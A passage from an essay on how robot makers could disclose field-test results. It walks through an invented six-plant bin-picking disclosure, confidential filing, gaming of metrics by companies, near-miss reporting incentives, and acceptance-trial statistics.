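> A K2 robot with a two-finger gripper picked brackets from bins into kits, using policy version 3.1, which ran on the robot and did not change during the test. An attempt succeeded if the robot put the right bracket in the right container within 60 seconds, undamaged and without help; retries were allowed. A safety intervention was a stop by a person or the scanner to prevent harm to someone. Assistance was counted separately. Each of six plants made 4,800 attempts, a number fixed in advance, over 80 robot-hours. The success rates were 97.8% at Plant A, 96.9% at B, 95.2% at C, 97.4% at D, 92.6% at E and 96.0% at F, or 27,643 of 28,800 attempts (96.0%) overall. These results exclude 31 failed attempts at Plant C after a worker knocked the camera out of place. The robot succeeded with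 97.9% of 25,300 loose brackets and 82.0% of 3,500 tangled ones. Each station was fitted with two lamps and a bin frame, and no training data came from these plants. One person supervised each robot, except at Plant E, where one person watched four. Supervisors had instructions to stop the robot whenever someone might come to harm. People made 12 emergency stops, the scanner made 231 protective stops, and the robots received assistance on 640 occasions. There were no injuries, but a separate camera logged 11 near misses, in which the arm moved faster than 0.25 metres per second within 20 centimetres of a person. Seven occurred at Plant E, including the only three in which no person or device stopped the robot. Plant inspectors scored every attempt. An outside laboratory compared the counts with the raw logs, rechecked video of 500 randomly chosen successes, and found no errors.

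The manager in Córdoba can calculate a prediction interval from the six plants' rates. If each rate is treated as exact, the formula for random-effects models gives a success rate of 87% to 99% for a seventh plant of the same kind. On a line that needs 480 brackets a shift, that means 5 to 64 failures. The manager can use this wide range to plan how many people might have to stand by.

Counting the tangled brackets in Córdoba would improve the estimate. If half are tangled, reweighting gives a success rate of about 90%, or 48 failures a shift. This assumes that Córdoba also installs the lamps and the bin frame, and that its brackets tangle in much the same way.

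The manager can also check how much the other disclosed details might change the result. Including the 31 excluded attempts lowers Plant C's rate from 95.2% to 94.6%, which hardly matters. Since the laboratory found no false successes in a sample of 500, the rule of three puts their share below 0.6%, so the scoring can't have inflated the overall rate by much.

A regulator reading the same page would learn more from the near misses than from the absence of injuries. Zero injuries in 480 robot-hours is weak evidence of safety, because the upper bound on the injury rate is still one per 160 hours. If all six plants were equally dangerous and near misses were independent, the chance of seven or more of the 11 happening at a single plant would be less than 1%. Plant E also had the least supervision, which may explain why nobody stopped the robot in three cases, but less easily explains why so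 many near misses happened there. Perhaps the robot stands beside a busy aisle. Whatever the cause, the regulator knows to inspect plant E first, and can combine these near misses with those of other companies that use the same definition.

### Trade secrets and cost

Companies have legitimate reasons to keep some of this private. A robot maker may not want rivals to learn how often its gripper jams, and a car maker may not want to reveal the pace of its production line. Ando accepts that field logs can contain personal data, customers' processes, building maps and sensitive details of failures.

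Most items on the list wouldn't reveal these secrets, because they cover results and conditions, not the policy's inner workings or the recordings used to train it. The company could file any sensitive item confidentially with a regulator and mark it as filed in the public version. EU machinery law already treats the log of a machine's safety software similarly.

A company could also publish a digital fingerprint of its full log, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, a proposal for governing robots, suggest storing fingerprints of signed assessment records on a blockchain. They note that a fingerprint shows only that a record existed at a certain time and hasn't changed since, not that the people behind it were competent. But if a company had published one, others could detect it if the company later altered a bad month's results.

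Several customers could also pool their results without revealing them to one another. Ando mentions secure aggregation, a method that lets a coordinator learn the sum of the customers' numbers but not the individual numbers. The sum alone would hide differences between sites, but if the customers also add up the squares of their success rates, the coordinator can calculate how much the rates vary.

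Confidential filing helps only if someone at the regulator reads the files. An industrial buyer can ask to see the details under a confidentiality agreement, but a householder can't. For home robots, at least the definitions, the counts and any harm caused should therefore be public.

Cost is a weaker objection for large companies. A robot can log its own attempts, and checking a sample takes little time. In the invented example, watching 500 one-minute videos takes about eight hours, compared with 480 hours for all 28,800. Running the robot at six plants is the expensive part, and a start-up with a single customer can't do it.

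That start-up can write "one site; variation between sites not measured", which costs nothing and is more honest than giving only a percentage. Ando designed the card with such cases in mind and worries about setting requirements that only large organisations can meet. The paper suggests that smaller teams use cheap simulated tests to prepare for gathering field evidence, not to replace it.

### Gaming and the stop button

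A company that knows what it must report can improve its figures without improving the robot, for example by choosing tidy plants, setting a generous time limit or defining a near miss so narrowly that few events qualify. Publishing the test plan in advance prevents some of this, and an outside auditor with access to the raw logs can find shifts missing from the reported figures. Neither measure stops a company from choosing easy plants, but a description of the test conditions lets buyers see when their own plant is harder.

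Ando tries to prevent another kind of gaming, in which a high success rate makes up for missing safety evidence. For example, a company that averaged 99% for task success and 41% for safety evidence could report a respectable 70%. The paper instead combines its measures into a readiness score with gates for critical areas such as safety, security and software updates. A robot that fails a gate can't compensate with better results elsewhere.

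Gates also have a drawback, because a company just below a threshold has a strong reason to count generously. Ando sets no universal thresholds and acknowledges that nobody has yet shown on a large scale that such scores predict later problems. The proposed check is to score robots at the start of a pilot, count their interventions per hour afterwards, and change the score if the better-rated robots don't need fewer interventions. Until someone does this, the individual items deserve more trust than any total score.

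The most serious objection is that publishing interventions may discourage supervisors from making them, as California's disengagement reports could. Eide and Holt's scheme would increase that pressure. It permits one robot to do one type of task at one site, and automatically suspends that permission after a minor injury or a near miss. Suspension is a sensible precaution, but it gives staff who want to keep the robot running a reason not to report near misses.

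The invented disclosure reduces this problem because a separate camera counts the near misses. A supervisor who hesitates gains nothing, since the near miss still appears in the log and the share of near misses that someone stopped goes down. Early stops are harder to treat fairly, because a supervisor who halts the arm half a metre from a colleague prevents the near miss, leaving a stop in the log with no apparent danger. A company should therefore publish stops but set no target for them, and keep them out of supervisors' performance reviews. It should avoid targets like Figure's zero interventions per shift at BMW, at least for stops that protect people.

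### False comparability

Two complete disclosures don't show which robot is better, because the higher success rate may come from easier conditions. A standard form looks official, so buyers could still use it to rank robots, as journalists used California's disengagement reports to rank companies.

Figures from different sites are not fully comparable, however detailed the site descriptions are. A fair comparison requires the same test for every robot. Scharf (2026) reports in *Entscheidungshilfe für die Industrie* that Fraunhofer IPA, a German applied research institute, is developing such a test for humanoids because reliable and comparable figures have been lacking. In a collision test there, the Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, exceeded the thresholds for pain. Collision measurements suit comparison well because a laboratory can have every robot strike the same sensor in the same way.

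Disclosures from working sites help predict how a robot will do somewhere else. Keeping the figures separate makes them less tempting to rank. Epoch AI assessed reliability, speed, cost and transfer to new places separately in its review of robot tasks. Eide and Holt also want a profile of separate scores as the main evidence, with any total only as a summary. Some readers will rank robots anyway, but they already do so with bare percentages.

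### Acceptance trials

Buyers can avoid many of these problems by testing the robot on their own line before paying the full price. In an acceptance trial, they choose the shifts, their inspectors score the attempts, and the results can stay private. They also measure the rate at the site where they will use the robot.

Suppose the manager in Córdoba wants a success rate of at least 95% and plans a trial of 1,000 picks. A strict rule accepts the robot only if the trial shows with 95% confidence that its true rate is above 95%, which allows at most 38 failures. A lenient rule allows 50 failures, or exactly 5%. If picks are independent, the robot's chances of passing are:

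| True success rate | At most 38 failures allowed | At most 50 failures allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 94% | Under 1% | 10% |
| 95% | 4% | 54% |
| 96% | 41% | 95% |
| 97% | 94% | Over 99% |

The strict rule protects the buyer, but it would reject a robot with a true success rate of 96% more than half the time. Under the lenient rule, which protects the seller, one in ten robots that succeed only 94% of the time would be accepted. A larger trial would reduce both risks. The buyer and seller should agree on the rule before the trial starts, because once they know the result, each will prefer the rule that favours them.

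The trial should also spread the picks over many days. With 100 picks on each of ten days and a correlation of 0.05 between picks on the same day, the 1,000 picks carry as much information as about 170 independent ones. The seller's engineers shouldn't change the policy during the trial, and the contract should provide for a shorter trial after each major update.

An acceptance trial gives much less information about safety. At one pick a minute, 1,000 picks take about 17 hours, which is far too short to measure how often a rare danger occurs. Eide and Holt propose a longer probation for robots that work near people in institutions such as care homes. The robot would need at least 400 supervised hours on the task at that site, with no more than 0.25 interventions per 100 hours attributable to its own behaviour. It would also have to follow its prescribed steps for handling problems at least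 98% of the time and have no unresolved near misses or injuries.

Over 400 hours, that limit allows one intervention. If interventions are independent, a robot that needs one every 100 hours on average, four times the allowed rate, would still pass this part of the test about 9% of the time. A robot exactly at the limit would fail about 26% of the time. Showing with 95% confidence that a robot meets the limit would take 1,200 hours without an intervention. A 400-hour run therefore makes more sense as a probation period than as proof of safety. Eide and Holt describe their thresholds as unvalidated proposals.

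Their scheme also requires a new record for work in a private home, even if the robot has evidence from an institution. A householder can't supervise a robot for 400 hours or have it fold a thousand towels. Consumer organisations could buy robots anonymously and test them in volunteers' homes, and sellers could offer a trial month with a full refund.
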